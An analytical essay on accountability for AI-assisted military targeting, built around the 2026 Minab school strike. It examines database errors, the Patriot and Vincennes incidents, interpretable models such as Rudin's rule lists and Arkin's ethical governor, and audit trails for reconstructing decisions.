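In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that officials had failed to recognise subtle changes in satellite images, and that analysts had either missed public information about the school or not added it to the database. Semafor called this an error that AI "would not be likely to make", because software can take in far more information than people. Reuters had found the school by scanning Iranian business listings.

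Others suspected automation from the start. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. In September, Bloomberg, reporting on the unpublished inquiry, cited heavy reliance on AI. It also said that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). Retired general David Petraeus said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a person had made the final decision.

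These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. People left a wrong entry in a database, a machine may have turned the entry into a recommendation, and people approved it. Semafor's sources could be right about the first step and Bloomberg about the second. Petraeus is talking about the third, and a human signature is little evidence of how much checking came before it.

Semafor's larger claim holds up less well. An AI system with access to business listings and recent images probably would have noticed a school, but one that relied mainly on MIDB would have repeated what MIDB contained, only faster. If Bloomberg's report is correct, AI made the error that Semafor thought unlikely, or at least passed it on. The Los Angeles Times report also undercuts the idea that human analysts simply missed the school, since one analyst saw the change and recorded it.

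### Which checks would have exposed the error beforehand

The easiest remedy would have been to link the analyst's note to the target's entry. The US military gives known sites a "basic encyclopedia" number, and if the analyst filed the note under the right number, software could have matched it to the entry. Anyone who opened the entry would then have seen the seven-year-old doubt about the target, though someone would still have had to act on it.

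The alerts are a harder case because, by CNN's account, the system contained a correct and timely warning and commanders went ahead anyway. More visibility would not have helped much. There was no rule keeping a target with an expired entry off the strike list until somebody re-verified it. Commanders will want exceptions to such a rule, for example when a missile launcher is about to fire. They could have them if the officer who makes an exception has to sign for it and give a reason. A fixed building on a low-priority list is about the worst candidate for an exception, because it would still have been there the following week.

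A limit on the age of images, like the 90-day rule in the warehouse example, would have required someone to obtain a picture like the one from December 2025. That would have saved the school only if the person had also checked whether the database's label for the building was still correct, because a new image can be added to a file without anyone updating the old label.

An internet search would also have been enough. At ten minutes each, searching for 1,000 sites takes about 167 hours, or one day's work for 21 analysts. Most fixed sites had been in the database for years, so the work could have started long before February. This undercuts the military's presumable defence that there was no time. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for a command failing to verify its intelligence. Finding 21 analysts might have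 been hard, though. Shanahan also said that targeting had withered as a career over two decades and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

### Records that could only explain it afterwards

A log could record what Maven recommended, which version of the software produced the recommendation, who opened the file and who approved it. Such a log and the damage assessment are useful for investigating what went wrong, but neither would by itself have stopped the missiles.

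That doesn't necessarily make them too late, because the strikes continued after 28 February and the same database presumably contained other old entries. What investigators learned from Minab could have protected other buildings. Cohen's sources say this did not happen as it should have. The first two stages of the battle damage assessment, which establish what a strike hit, took less than a week and indicated that the US was responsible. The third stage, a review of all the relevant imagery and intelligence, usually by DIA analysts, had not begun by early July. Central Command also restricted the interviews with those involved to a handful of officers, so commanders still choosing targets couldn't learn from them.

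A US official instead told Cohen that the strike needed an independent inquiry, which superseded the third stage, and that the two could not run at once. One of Cohen's sources replied that they could have. The sources also suggested a motive for avoiding the DIA's review. A year earlier, the agency's assessment of strikes on Iranian nuclear sites had contradicted Trump's public claims, and the agency's director later lost his job.

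### Would an interpretable model have helped?

Suppose Maven were as simple as Tally, the program in the warehouse example that adds up points. It gives four points to any building that the database lists as a naval facility and two to any building within 200 metres of a confirmed base, and it nominates any building that scores at least five. The school scores six. An officer can follow every step, and the sum is correct, but the school is nominated because the database wrongly lists it as a naval facility.

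The officer could also test what the result depends on by changing the label from "naval facility" to "school", which lowers the score to two and removes the nomination. But she would run that test only if she already doubted the label, in which case she could simply check it.

Interpretability would have been more useful to an auditor before the war. Reading Tally's rules, she would have seen that a single database field could put a building most of the way onto the target list, and she would then have asked how many of those fields anyone had verified recently. An opaque model could depend on the same field and still have a good accuracy figure, so an auditor might not notice the dependence.

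This assumes that Maven took the label from the database. If it classified the building from imagery instead, the model's internal workings matter much more. The radar networks in Shaya's experiments recognised vehicles partly from the ground around them. An image classifier that also relied on surroundings might well label a school as military because it stands next to a naval base. Correcting the database would not fix this. Testers would have to look for the problem by showing the model civilian buildings beside military ones.

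It is also possible that Maven's data included the information about the school and the software still ranked the site highly. An auditor would then want to know what raised a site's score and whether evidence that a building was civilian could lower it.

### Legal assessments

The law of war does not punish every mistake, but it requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it is not (Human Rights Watch, 2026). On that basis, Human Rights Watch rejected the idea that the strike was a blameless mistake. The International Commission of Jurists (2026) told the UN Human Rights Council in March that the attack was unlawful, and noted that the law prohibits failing to take precautions as well as directly attacking civilian objects.

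The UN mission went furthest. In September it found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime by launching indiscriminate attacks, as Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports. In law, an attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, however accurately the weapon lands. Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) adds that the investigators thought US forces had acted recklessly.

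Recklessness means, roughly, knowing about a serious risk and going ahead regardless, so the reported alerts are central to the case. An officer who relied on an entry that looked current has a defence, but a much weaker one if she dismissed an on-screen alert to re-verify it. A log of who saw the alert and who overrode it could clear some officers and incriminate others. CNN's anonymous sources say that senior commanders, who are not named, made the decision.

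"Reasonable grounds" is also a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and the mission cannot bring criminal cases, as CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) points out. The mission wrote to Washington three times and received no reply, according to Shalev.

### What the military changed

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Some targeting experts had told the Los Angeles Times that they wanted similar checks, such as software that compares the target list with Google Maps and sends any mismatch to a person. The Pentagon also announced a programme for AI agents after the strike.

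A check of this kind would probably have caught the error at Minab, because the school was in public listings and its play area was visible on Google Earth. It would be less likely to identify a clinic that opened last month or an unmapped shelter. It needs sources that are independent of the target database, or it will repeat the database's mistakes. On 28 February, the system reportedly already had a warning that commanders could ignore. A better warning helps only if someone has the time to investigate it and the authority to hold the target back. WYSU (2026) reports that the military had cut its civilian-protection teams by 90 percent, so the command had fewer people to do this than before.

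### How far to look across the system

The Minab strike supports Ananny and Crawford's advice to examine the connections among a system's parts. An inspector with full access to Maven's code might have found nothing wrong. The evidence of what went wrong was in a tool that didn't exchange data with a database, a peacetime priority list that neglected Iran's navy, and the pressure on junior officers to produce targets.

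The case also shows how an institution can delay an answer by pointing to how broad the failures were. The official who spoke to Cohen said the inquiry was delayed because the failures went back years and involved multiple layers of potential missteps. That may be true, but according to CNN's sources, particular commanders also approved a list they had been told was out of date, and a history of bad databases should not obscure responsibility for that decision. An audit has to cover both the years of neglect and the approval, and name someone responsible for each.

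An audit that covers the whole system still needs to look inside the software. If Bloomberg is right about Maven's recommendation, investigators need to know what the software based it on, because a stale label and a faulty image classifier require different fixes.

The inquiry may already contain the answer. A general from outside Central Command submitted a first version in April, and Cooper said on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Until somebody publishes it, outsiders can't tell whether Maven originated the nomination or passed on an old one, whether the DIA vetted the target, who overrode the alerts, or whether the school was ever on the no-strike list. Trump told Fox News in July that he doubted "anybody is ever going to be able to say what happened there".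 Most of these questions concern who entered, saw or approved something in a computer system, and an investigator could look up the answers if the military kept the logs.

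## Decision logic written as rules or interpretable models

Investigators of the Minab strike need the logs partly because they can't tell from the software itself why a target was chosen. Some engineers want to write decision logic that people can follow, as explicit rules or simple models. Armies have long used such logic, because programmers wrote the rules of older weapons by hand. The software of the Patriot air-defence missile was readable in this sense but still contributed to disasters in 1991 and 2003.

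### Readable code at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, traced the failure to an arithmetic error in the system's calculations.

Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, so the computer multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. A binary computer can't store 0.1 exactly, much as nobody can write one third exactly in decimals. Patriot's 24-bit registers cut the number short and left it too small by about 0.000000095, so the computed time lost that many seconds with every tick. Douglas Arnold works out the total in the University of Toronto's *Two disasters caused by computer arithmetic errors*. The battery had been running for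 about 100 hours, which contain

100 × 60 × 60 × 10 = 3,600,000 ticks,

and the accumulated error was therefore

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

A Scud travels hundreds of metres in a third of a second. GAO calculated that the "range gate", the patch of sky where the radar looks next for the missile, had shifted by 687 metres. Arnold assumes a slower Scud and gets about 570 metres. Either shift was far too large, because by GAO's figures Patriot would lose its target at about 137 metres, a shift it reached after 20 hours of running.

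Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* points out that rounding alone does not explain the miss. A radar tracks a missile using the time between two pulses, and if both clock readings are equally slow, the error disappears when the computer subtracts one from the other. But when programmers adapted Patriot to fast ballistic missiles, they added a more accurate conversion and did not insert it in all of the half a dozen or so places that needed it, so the errors no longer always cancelled.

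If two pulses came exactly one second apart after 100 hours, using the old conversion for both would give an interval of 360,000.6567 − 359,999.6567 = 1 second. Using the new conversion for only the later pulse would give 360,001.0000 − 359,999.6567 = 1.3433 seconds. The incomplete improvement had made a harmless inaccuracy dangerous. Each line of the code made sense on its own, so to find the error, an auditor would have had to compare all the places where the program converted time.

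The Army knew about the problem before the Scud arrived. On 11 February it received Israeli data showing that the range gate shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. The shift grew steadily with time, and Patriot could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50 percent, so the Army could have calculated that the limit was 20 hours. According to GAO, officials didn't do this because they assumed that nobody ran a battery for so long. They released corrected software on 16 February and warned users on 21 February about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The correction reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the Scud struck. Until then, crews could have prevented the problem by restarting the system every few hours, which took 60 to 90 seconds.

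Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all, so working clocks might not have saved the soldiers. But the readable code did help engineers find the fault and fix it within days, though they didn't recognize its practical consequence in time.

### A Tornado that matched the rules

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq and killed both crew members. Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. Its criteria for such missiles included their flight profile and the lack of a reply to an electronic "friend or foe" signal.

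According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide. The Tornado met them when it began its descent. Its identification equipment sent no reply because of a fault that the Tornado's crew didn't know about. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

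The British inquiry could identify the rule that had matched the wrong object and say how to improve it, by basing its criteria on the known missile threat from Iraq. No inquiry could get that from a learned model's weights. The rules had worked as written. US investigators also concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures, and found no negligence, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

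A tester could have discovered the flaw before the war by feeding the flight paths of friendly aircraft into the classification software, with the identification signal switched off, and counting how many it classified as missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, found that the identification system had already performed poorly in many training exercises, which was good reason to run such a test. During the 30-day campaign, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. If just one sortie in 10,000 had combined a missile-like descent with a missing identification signal, the rules would have matched about four friendly aircraft.

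In *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, calls the system's engagement rules "brittle", meaning that they handled unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably. He had warned about Patriot's automation in an unpublished 1992 paper. After the war, an Army investigator read that paper and told him it had predicted everything.

Hawley describes a second shootdown in the same campaign, which killed an American pilot. Radar interference had produced a false missile track. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode and one fired as soon as a launcher became available. The interceptor found no missile and hit a Navy F-18. The rule was very simple, but the officer either didn't know that it applied or forgot it under pressure.

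*Machine Failing* (2024) uses the 2003 shootdowns to support a theory that flaws in how militaries buy and develop software contribute to accidents. On that theory, the flaws need to be fixed during procurement and development, long before a crew has one minute to act. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes a certification process for military AI that includes a review of design choices before the government awards a contract. For a system whose decision logic is written as rules, that review could include the test that nobody ran on Patriot.

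### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Patriot's criteria were written by hand, and armies and companies had good reasons to look for something better. Schraagen (2024) recounts in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* that the "expert systems" of the 1980s, which stored specialists' knowledge as rules, worked only within a narrow scope and needed people to fill the gaps. Deep neural networks later avoided much of the labour of writing knowledge down, but their decision logic is harder to read.

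Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that for high-stakes decisions this was often a bad bargain. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a program can learn from data and still produce a model short enough to read. Her main example comes from American courts, which use a commercial score called COMPAS to predict whether a person will be arrested again. COMPAS draws on more than 130 factors, and its maker keeps the formula secret. A program called CORELS produced a list that was about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for

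- men aged 18 to 20,
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and
- anyone with more than three priors.

It predicts no arrest for everybody else.

CORELS finds such a list by minimising

share of cases wrong + *λ* × number of rules,

where *λ* is the price of an extra rule. If *λ* is 0.01, the program adds a rule only when doing so removes at least one percentage point of error. For example, a four-rule list with 12 percent errors has a total of 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.16. A ten-rule list with 9 percent errors has a total of 0.09 + 0.10 = 0.19, so the program chooses the shorter one. Someone has to set *λ*, and thereby decide how much accuracy a readable model is worth.

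Rudin objects, largely on logical grounds, to the usual alternative of a black box with a post-hoc explanation. If the explanation matched the model perfectly, nobody would need the model. If it matches 90 percent of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong and the user doesn't know which. An explanation can also predict every output correctly but be based on the wrong factors. This argument is strongest against explanations that come from a second, simpler model. It is weaker against experiments that change the input and rerun the original model, though Rudin doubts that these are enough for high-stakes decisions either.

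Simple models are also less prone to clerical error. If typists get 1 percent of entries wrong, a form with 130 entries has about a 73 percent chance of containing at least one mistake (1 − 0.99^130). With five entries, the chance is about 5 percent.

Rudin calls the commonly assumed trade-off between simplicity and accuracy a "myth" for structured data, meaning tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or number of arrests. When she helped to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent on the same data. The team gained far more by interpreting the results, which exposed mistakes in the data and false assumptions about how the data were generated.

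She also gives a reason accurate simple models might be common. Many different models often fit a limited set of data about equally well, and she calls these models the Rashomon set. The larger and more varied that set is, the more likely it is to contain one a person can understand. This is a reason to search for such a model, though she doesn't guarantee that one exists. An army that searched and found none would at least learn what it gains by using a black box.

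In targeting, her argument applies most directly to scoring people. The features that the commander of Unit 8200 listed would fit easily into a table. A readable model might be a rule like "nominate any man who changed phones twice and moved house once." An officer would rightly find that rule much harder to approve than a score of 87. But without confirmed civilians in the data, nobody could check whether the rule was as accurate as the black box.

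Rudin proposes that regulators ban black-box models wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker proposal is that anyone introducing a black box must also report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A defence ministry could write this reporting requirement into its contracts now. It would take some analysts' time and would force the vendor to try interpretable methods.

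One objection is that an enemy who had read the list of rules could evade it. Rudin replies that people can game a system mainly when it measures the wrong thing. Someone who improves his credit score, for example, should have become a better borrower. This reasoning holds for some military rules, such as one that flags moving rockets, because a militia that stops moving them to avoid a match has done what the army wanted. It does not hold for a rule that flags changing phones, because a militant can avoid a match by keeping the same phone without changing anything else he does.

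### From tables to images

Unlike the columns of a table, the individual pixels in a satellite image have no clear meaning, so even a short rule such as "if pixel 4,112 is bright, predict a tank" wouldn't explain the prediction. Rudin accepts that her methods for tables don't carry over to images, and that researchers first have to define what an interpretable image model would be.

Rudin's answer is a network that classifies images by comparison. During training, it selects parts of the training images as prototypes, such as the head or throat of a particular species of sparrow. Given a new photograph, it finds the parts that resemble its prototypes, measures how close each match is, and adds up the weighted matches to choose a species. The user can see which parts matched which prototypes, and these are the same matches the network used to make its choice. She reports that such networks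 were harder to train but about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were built from.

This could help with the radar classifiers that Shaya tested, which partly recognised vehicles by the ground around them. If some of a classifier's prototypes were patches of bare soil, an auditor would see the problem without running an experiment. But the network also learns what counts as similar, so an auditor might see that it matched a lorry's cab to a rocket launcher's and, as with a heat map, still not know why.

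Her reply is therefore weaker for images than for tables. She gives examples of tables where the black box added nothing, but for images she has a design that makes only the last part of the calculation readable, illustrated with bird photographs. Her paper also does not offer a readable substitute for a language model that summarises intelligence reports, a job that Claude could do inside Maven.

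### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, put readable rules between a robot's weapon and its perception and planning systems, which he left unchanged. He called this component an "ethical governor", after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It is one of four parts of his architecture, according to Just Security's *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. Another restricts the actions the robot can choose, and a third updates the robot's constraints after it acts.

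The governor's rules are either prohibitions or obligations. Prohibitions, such as a ban on attacking hospitals, come from the law of war or from mission orders. Obligations, such as an instruction to engage enemy convoys, come only from mission orders. Each rule has a logical form for the computer and a plain English description for people. Arkin told Robohub that logic based on prohibitions, obligations and permissions is a more transparent framework, though he called it just one approach.

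When the robot proposes an attack, the governor permits it only if all of these conditions hold:

target identified with enough certainty **and** no prohibition applies **and** at least one obligation applies **and** expected harm is acceptable.

To test the last condition, the governor searches the available weapons and release points for the combination that does the least harm. If any condition fails, it blocks the attack. It can also report which rule caused the block, and an auditor could check that report against the rule.

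Arkin's team tried the governor on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone detected enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor permitted the attack after finding a weapon release point that would spare both buildings, although the strike might kill the people in the taxi.

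The cemetery rule shows the value of readability because a reader can find something in it to dispute. Its plain-language description prohibits attacks on cultural property, but its logical form prohibits attacks on anyone *near* a cultural landmark. That is a broader ban, and someone must also decide what distance counts as near. A lawyer could quickly spot the difference and tell the programmers which version to use.

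Arkin's ethical governor relies on robots telling combatants from civilians accurately enough, which he assumed they would eventually do. An auditor who checked only the governor's rules could not tell whether the robot had mistaken a civilian for a soldier. If a drone mistook mourners at a roadside burial for soldiers and had no cemetery on its map, the governor could apply every rule correctly and still permit the attack.

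Writing the rules was also hard. Arkin needed nearly 100 pages to formalise loose military concepts such as "return fire" and "ambush", Route Fifty's *The ethics of robot warriors* (2008) reported. According to Communications of the ACM's *Ethical Robots*, it was unclear whether or when the US Defense Department would use the system.

### TRACE and its simulated warehouse

More recent designs build readable structure into the whole system instead of one gate at the end. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026) presents TRACE, a framework that divides a robot's decision into four layers. The first identifies objects and links each one to the sensor readings behind it. The second infers things the sensors can't observe directly, such as whether an aisle is blocked. The third chooses an action and records the alternatives it considered, along with the conditions that would have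 changed the choice. The fourth compares what the robot did with what it intended.

In Temel's example, a warehouse robot stops because a worker is 1.5 metres away and the estimated risk of collision is 0.70. It would have slowed down instead if the worker had been at least two metres away, and carried on if the risk had been below 0.2. This explanation is much more useful than a heat map, because a safety inspector can ask whether two metres is far enough.

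Temel reports that the framework traced 98.6 percent of the factors in its decisions to sensor evidence, and that an investigator could reconstruct 98.1 percent of the decisions. These figures come from 500 decision cycles of a simulated warehouse robot. Temel estimated the much lower figures for rival methods from their design, without running them.

The reconstruction figure is also less informative than it seems. Temel says that 23 of the 500 records were incomplete, which would make the rate 95.4 percent, not 98.1. The simulation was also programmed to cut short 2 percent of the robot's reasons and time out 2.5 percent of its alternatives. Together, those failures would leave about 4.5 percent of the records incomplete (1 − 0.98 × 0.975), or 22 in 500, so the experiment roughly reproduced the failure rates that Temel had put in.

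On real hardware, TRACE would still have a more basic limit, because its measures show whether a record exists but not whether it is true. TRACE can use a neural network in its first layer. If that network mistook a crouching worker for a box, TRACE could produce a complete chain of records from the camera image to the box to the decision to keep moving. The chain would be very useful to an investigator because it would show exactly where the error entered, but the investigator would still have to examine the network.

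### A rule list for one nomination

Suppose an army combines a learned classifier, which proposes buildings from images, with six rules that determine which proposals can go to a commander. A proposal that fails any rule is removed. The classifier gives one walled building a score of 0.87 for "weapons store", and the building passes all six rules.

| Rule | Entry for this building | What an auditor can check |
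|---|---|---|
| 1. The newest image is at most 90 days old | 12 days | The date in the image file |
| 2. At least two independent sources support the nomination | Satellite image; informant's report | Where each source got its information |
| 3. No protected site lies within 100 metres | None found | The no-strike list, public maps and business listings |
| 4. The classifier score is at least 0.80 | 0.87 | The threshold, model version and comparison |
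| 5. Expected civilian deaths are at most 2 | 1 | The assumptions and the sum |
| 6. A named officer approves, and did not set the thresholds | Major Holt | Her authority and the history of the settings |

An auditor could check rules 1, 3 and 6 in an afternoon without understanding machine learning, because the checks involve reading a date, repeating a map search and finding out who changed a threshold.

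Rule 2 takes more work because independence is hard to establish. If an intelligence officer showed the informant the satellite image and asked whether this was the weapons store, the informant's answer was not independent of the image. The classifier's score also came from that image, so what look like three separate pieces of evidence may all depend on one picture.

The auditor can read Rule 4 and confirm that 0.87 is greater than 0.80, but she can't learn from it why the model produced 0.87, for example whether it responded to crates, a fence or the neighbourhood. She also can't tell whether 87 of every 100 buildings with that score really are weapons stores. To find that out, somebody would have to follow up a sample of buildings with similar scores.

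The opacity also leaks into rule 5. The estimate of one civilian death assumes that the building is a weapons store with few people inside. Suppose that if it is actually a home, the strike would kill 12. Taking the score at face value as a probability, the expected number of deaths is

0.87 × 1 + 0.13 × 12 = 2.43,

which is above the limit of 2. The same building therefore passes if the rule treats the classifier as certainly right and fails if the rule allows for its doubt. If only 70 percent of such buildings are really weapons stores, the figure rises to 4.3. A reader who saw only "expected civilian deaths: 1" would never guess that the answer depended on the classifier.

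An auditor can measure some of this dependence by deleting rule 4, running last month's proposals again and seeing how the approved list changes. But those proposals would include only buildings the classifier had already selected. A better test, like the Patriot test but for buildings, would take a few hundred bakeries, clinics, homes and warehouses that the army knows to be civilian, run them through the whole process and count how many reach Major Holt. This would measure how often the classifier and the rules fail together, though it wouldn't explain the 0.87.

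### Whether a rule can contain a legal judgement

The law of war contains no fixed number like the limit of two deaths in rule 5. Its principle of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. A strike expected to kill one civilian can therefore be unlawful if the anticipated advantage is very small.

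Arkin's prototype used a table to make this comparison. It rated military necessity from 1 to 5 and civilian harm as none, low, medium or high. The governor permitted no civilian harm at level 1, low harm at level 2, medium harm at levels 3 and 4, and high harm, with no upper limit, at level 5. Arkin's team chose these values only for demonstration, but the level 5 rule conflicts with the law, which doesn't permit unlimited civilian deaths for any military advantage.

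Adding a fifth category for extreme harm would fix that row, but it wouldn't settle where "high" ends or who decides that a target is level 5. Destroying a bridge may bring a great advantage on the night an enemy column needs to cross it and very little a week later. A rule can reflect that change only if a person reassesses the bridge and enters a new number. That number is the person's judgement, and an auditor who finds a 5 in the file can see that someone made a decision but not why.

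Programmers could add more conditions, such as time of day, alternative routes and the enemy's reserves, and some would improve the rules. But Arkin's 100 pages suggest how quickly such a project grows, and Rudin's case for readable models depends on the models being short. A list of 200 conditions might follow the law more closely than six rules do, but Major Holt couldn't use it in the time she has.

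Fixed limits still have advantages over unrecorded judgement. Commanders and lawyers can debate them calmly before a war, they apply equally whether an officer is frightened or angry, and an auditor can see when somebody changes them. They work well as grounds for stopping an attack or sending it to a more senior commander.

Casualty thresholds work badly as permission. If every nomination below two expected deaths passes automatically, the threshold becomes an allowance, and nobody has to ask whether the target was worth even one death. Rule 5 should therefore only block nominations. A separate rule could require Major Holt to write down what military advantage she expects and why the harm would not be excessive. Software can check that she has written something, but another person has to read it and judge whether her reasoning is good.

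## Records that let investigators reconstruct a decision

Anyone who reviews Major Holt's written reasons will also want to know what was on her screen when she wrote them. US military investigators could largely answer that kind of question about the cruiser Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards the ship, and reported it at 7,800 feet, descending, at 445 knots. According to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the ship's data tapes showed that the aircraft had climbed steadily from take-off and was flying at about 380 knots when the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet.

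The tapes came from Aegis, the ship's combat system, and recorded the position of every tracked aircraft second by second, along with most of the buttons that operators had pressed. A courier took them to a Navy laboratory in Virginia, where staff signed for them and made copies. Investigators used this data to find a likely source of the F-14 label. An operator had set his console to read identification signals from the area around the airport, and left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. The console may well have picked up a military code from an aircraft on the ground.

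Investigators also traced the source of the 7,800-foot altitude figure. One crew member remembered seeing it on his console, and the airliner had been at that height, but 33 seconds after the missile struck, as it fell towards the sea.

Investigators never settled why an operator had called out a falling altitude before the launch, when his screen would have shown a rising one. Two Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts the data to fit what he expects. Investigators also thought he might have read out the range, which was falling, and that others heard it as altitude. The tapes can't be used to choose between these explanations because they recorded what the system displayed, not what he perceived.

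Investigators could not extract data from the ship's display system, so they could not determine what the captain and two senior officers had done at their consoles. One of those officers had passed the false altitude to the captain, although the readout in front of him showed the aircraft climbing.

Although the flight path was beyond dispute, senior commanders disagreed about what had caused the decision. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last false altitude report might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that this report alone would have settled the matter. Crist issued a letter of censure to the officer who had passed on the report, but the secretary of defense had it withdrawn. The tapes also led to a proposal that the ship's large screens be able to show altitude, which they could not do in real time.

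### What a sufficient record holds

Aegis measured the airliner's altitude, so investigators needed only that measurement. When a learned model produces a score, investigators need much more than the score. The table shows what a record might contain for the walled building that Major Holt approved.

| Part of the record | Entry for this building | What it helps investigators find out |
|---|---|---|
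| Inputs, with dates and sources | Satellite image, 12 days old; informant's report | Whether the evidence was current and independent |
| Model version | Classifier 3.2 | Which model to rerun |
| Settings | Threshold 0.80, unchanged for a month | Whether someone had loosened the system |
| Output and confidence | "Weapons store", 0.87 | What the software contributed |
| Alternatives shown | "Bakery", 0.09, not displayed | Whether the officer saw another possibility |
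| Alerts | "Use last verified in 2019", dismissed at 09:41 | Who knew about a problem, and when |
| Human edits | Analyst changed expected deaths from 3 to 1 | Whether a person moved the case past a limit |
| Approver and time spent | Major Holt, four minutes | How much checking was possible |

The analyst's edit may matter most, because it turned a nomination that would have exceeded the limit of two expected deaths into one that passed. He may have had a good reason, such as a new count of the people inside. If the record showed only the final figure, nobody would know to ask him.

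The record should also include rejected nominations. Without them, investigators can't tell whether an officer who approved 400 nominations rejected another 250 or approved every one, which would call for an explanation.

Investigators need some records from months before the nomination. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) builds on Joshua Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021), which proposes traceability as a way to make accountability concrete in computing systems. The audit trail it describes follows a language model from its training data through testing, approval and daily use, including the instructions that staff wrote for it and the databases they connected to it. Separate entries for human decisions record who authorised a model, for what purpose and on what conditions, and who waived a standard control, why,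 and for how long. Software can enforce some of this by refusing to deploy a model that has no approval on file.

The design also allows for systems built by several companies. In a system like Maven, the platform's maker and the language model's maker might each refuse to share internal logs. Under Ojewale and colleagues' scheme, each could instead give the army signed references to its log entries, with version numbers and a few other harmless details, so that an auditor could at least link a nomination to the exact model behind it. The researchers have built a small open-source version and worked through two imagined cases, a bank's mortgage chatbot and a program that drafts doctors' notes. This work shows that the logging is feasible, but not yet that auditors would reach the right answer by using it.

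### When a replay gives a different answer

With the inputs, model and settings on file, an investigator can run the decision again. She may still not get the original result.

One cause is that computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. In the usual format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out as 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes out as 0.6. A graphics chip splits a model's additions among thousands of small processors, and the order of the additions can vary between runs. The difference is almost always harmless, but it can push a score across a threshold if the two are very close. Language models are also random by design, since they usually draw each word according to its probability. One different word early on can lead to a different summary.

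The investigator can use this by rerunning the model many times. If it recommends the building in 60 runs out of 200, the original recommendation depended a good deal on chance, and Major Holt should have known that when she saw it.

Changes outside the model are more troublesome. Suppose staff had corrected the database entry for the Minab school the day after the strike. A replay using the live database would have found a school and nominated nothing, which would suggest that the software played no part in the strike. The record therefore has to include a copy of whatever the system looked up, as it stood at the time. Somebody also has to keep the model. If a vendor retires old versions every six months, last year's decisions can become impossible to replay unless the contract requires the vendor to preserve those versions.

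Nobody can replay the officer. She now knows what the building was, and she is no longer in a hurry.

An exact replay only reproduces the score of 0.87, and investigators still have to experiment with changed inputs to explain it. Ojewale and colleagues accept that an audit trail shows the order of events but that their causes remain open to interpretation.

### A flight recorder for robots

Aviation has relied on flight recorders since 1958, and modern ones track more than 1,000 measurements. *The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed an equivalent for every robot. The name is confusing because "black box" can also mean an opaque system, whereas this recorder is meant to make a machine less opaque.

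Such a recorder explains more about some machines than others. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) argues that recording the internal states of a robot's ethical governor would let an investigator discover exactly why it made a wrong decision. That is plausible for a governor like Arkin's, whose states are readable conditions such as "no prohibition applies". An equally complete recording of a neural network's activations would explain far less.

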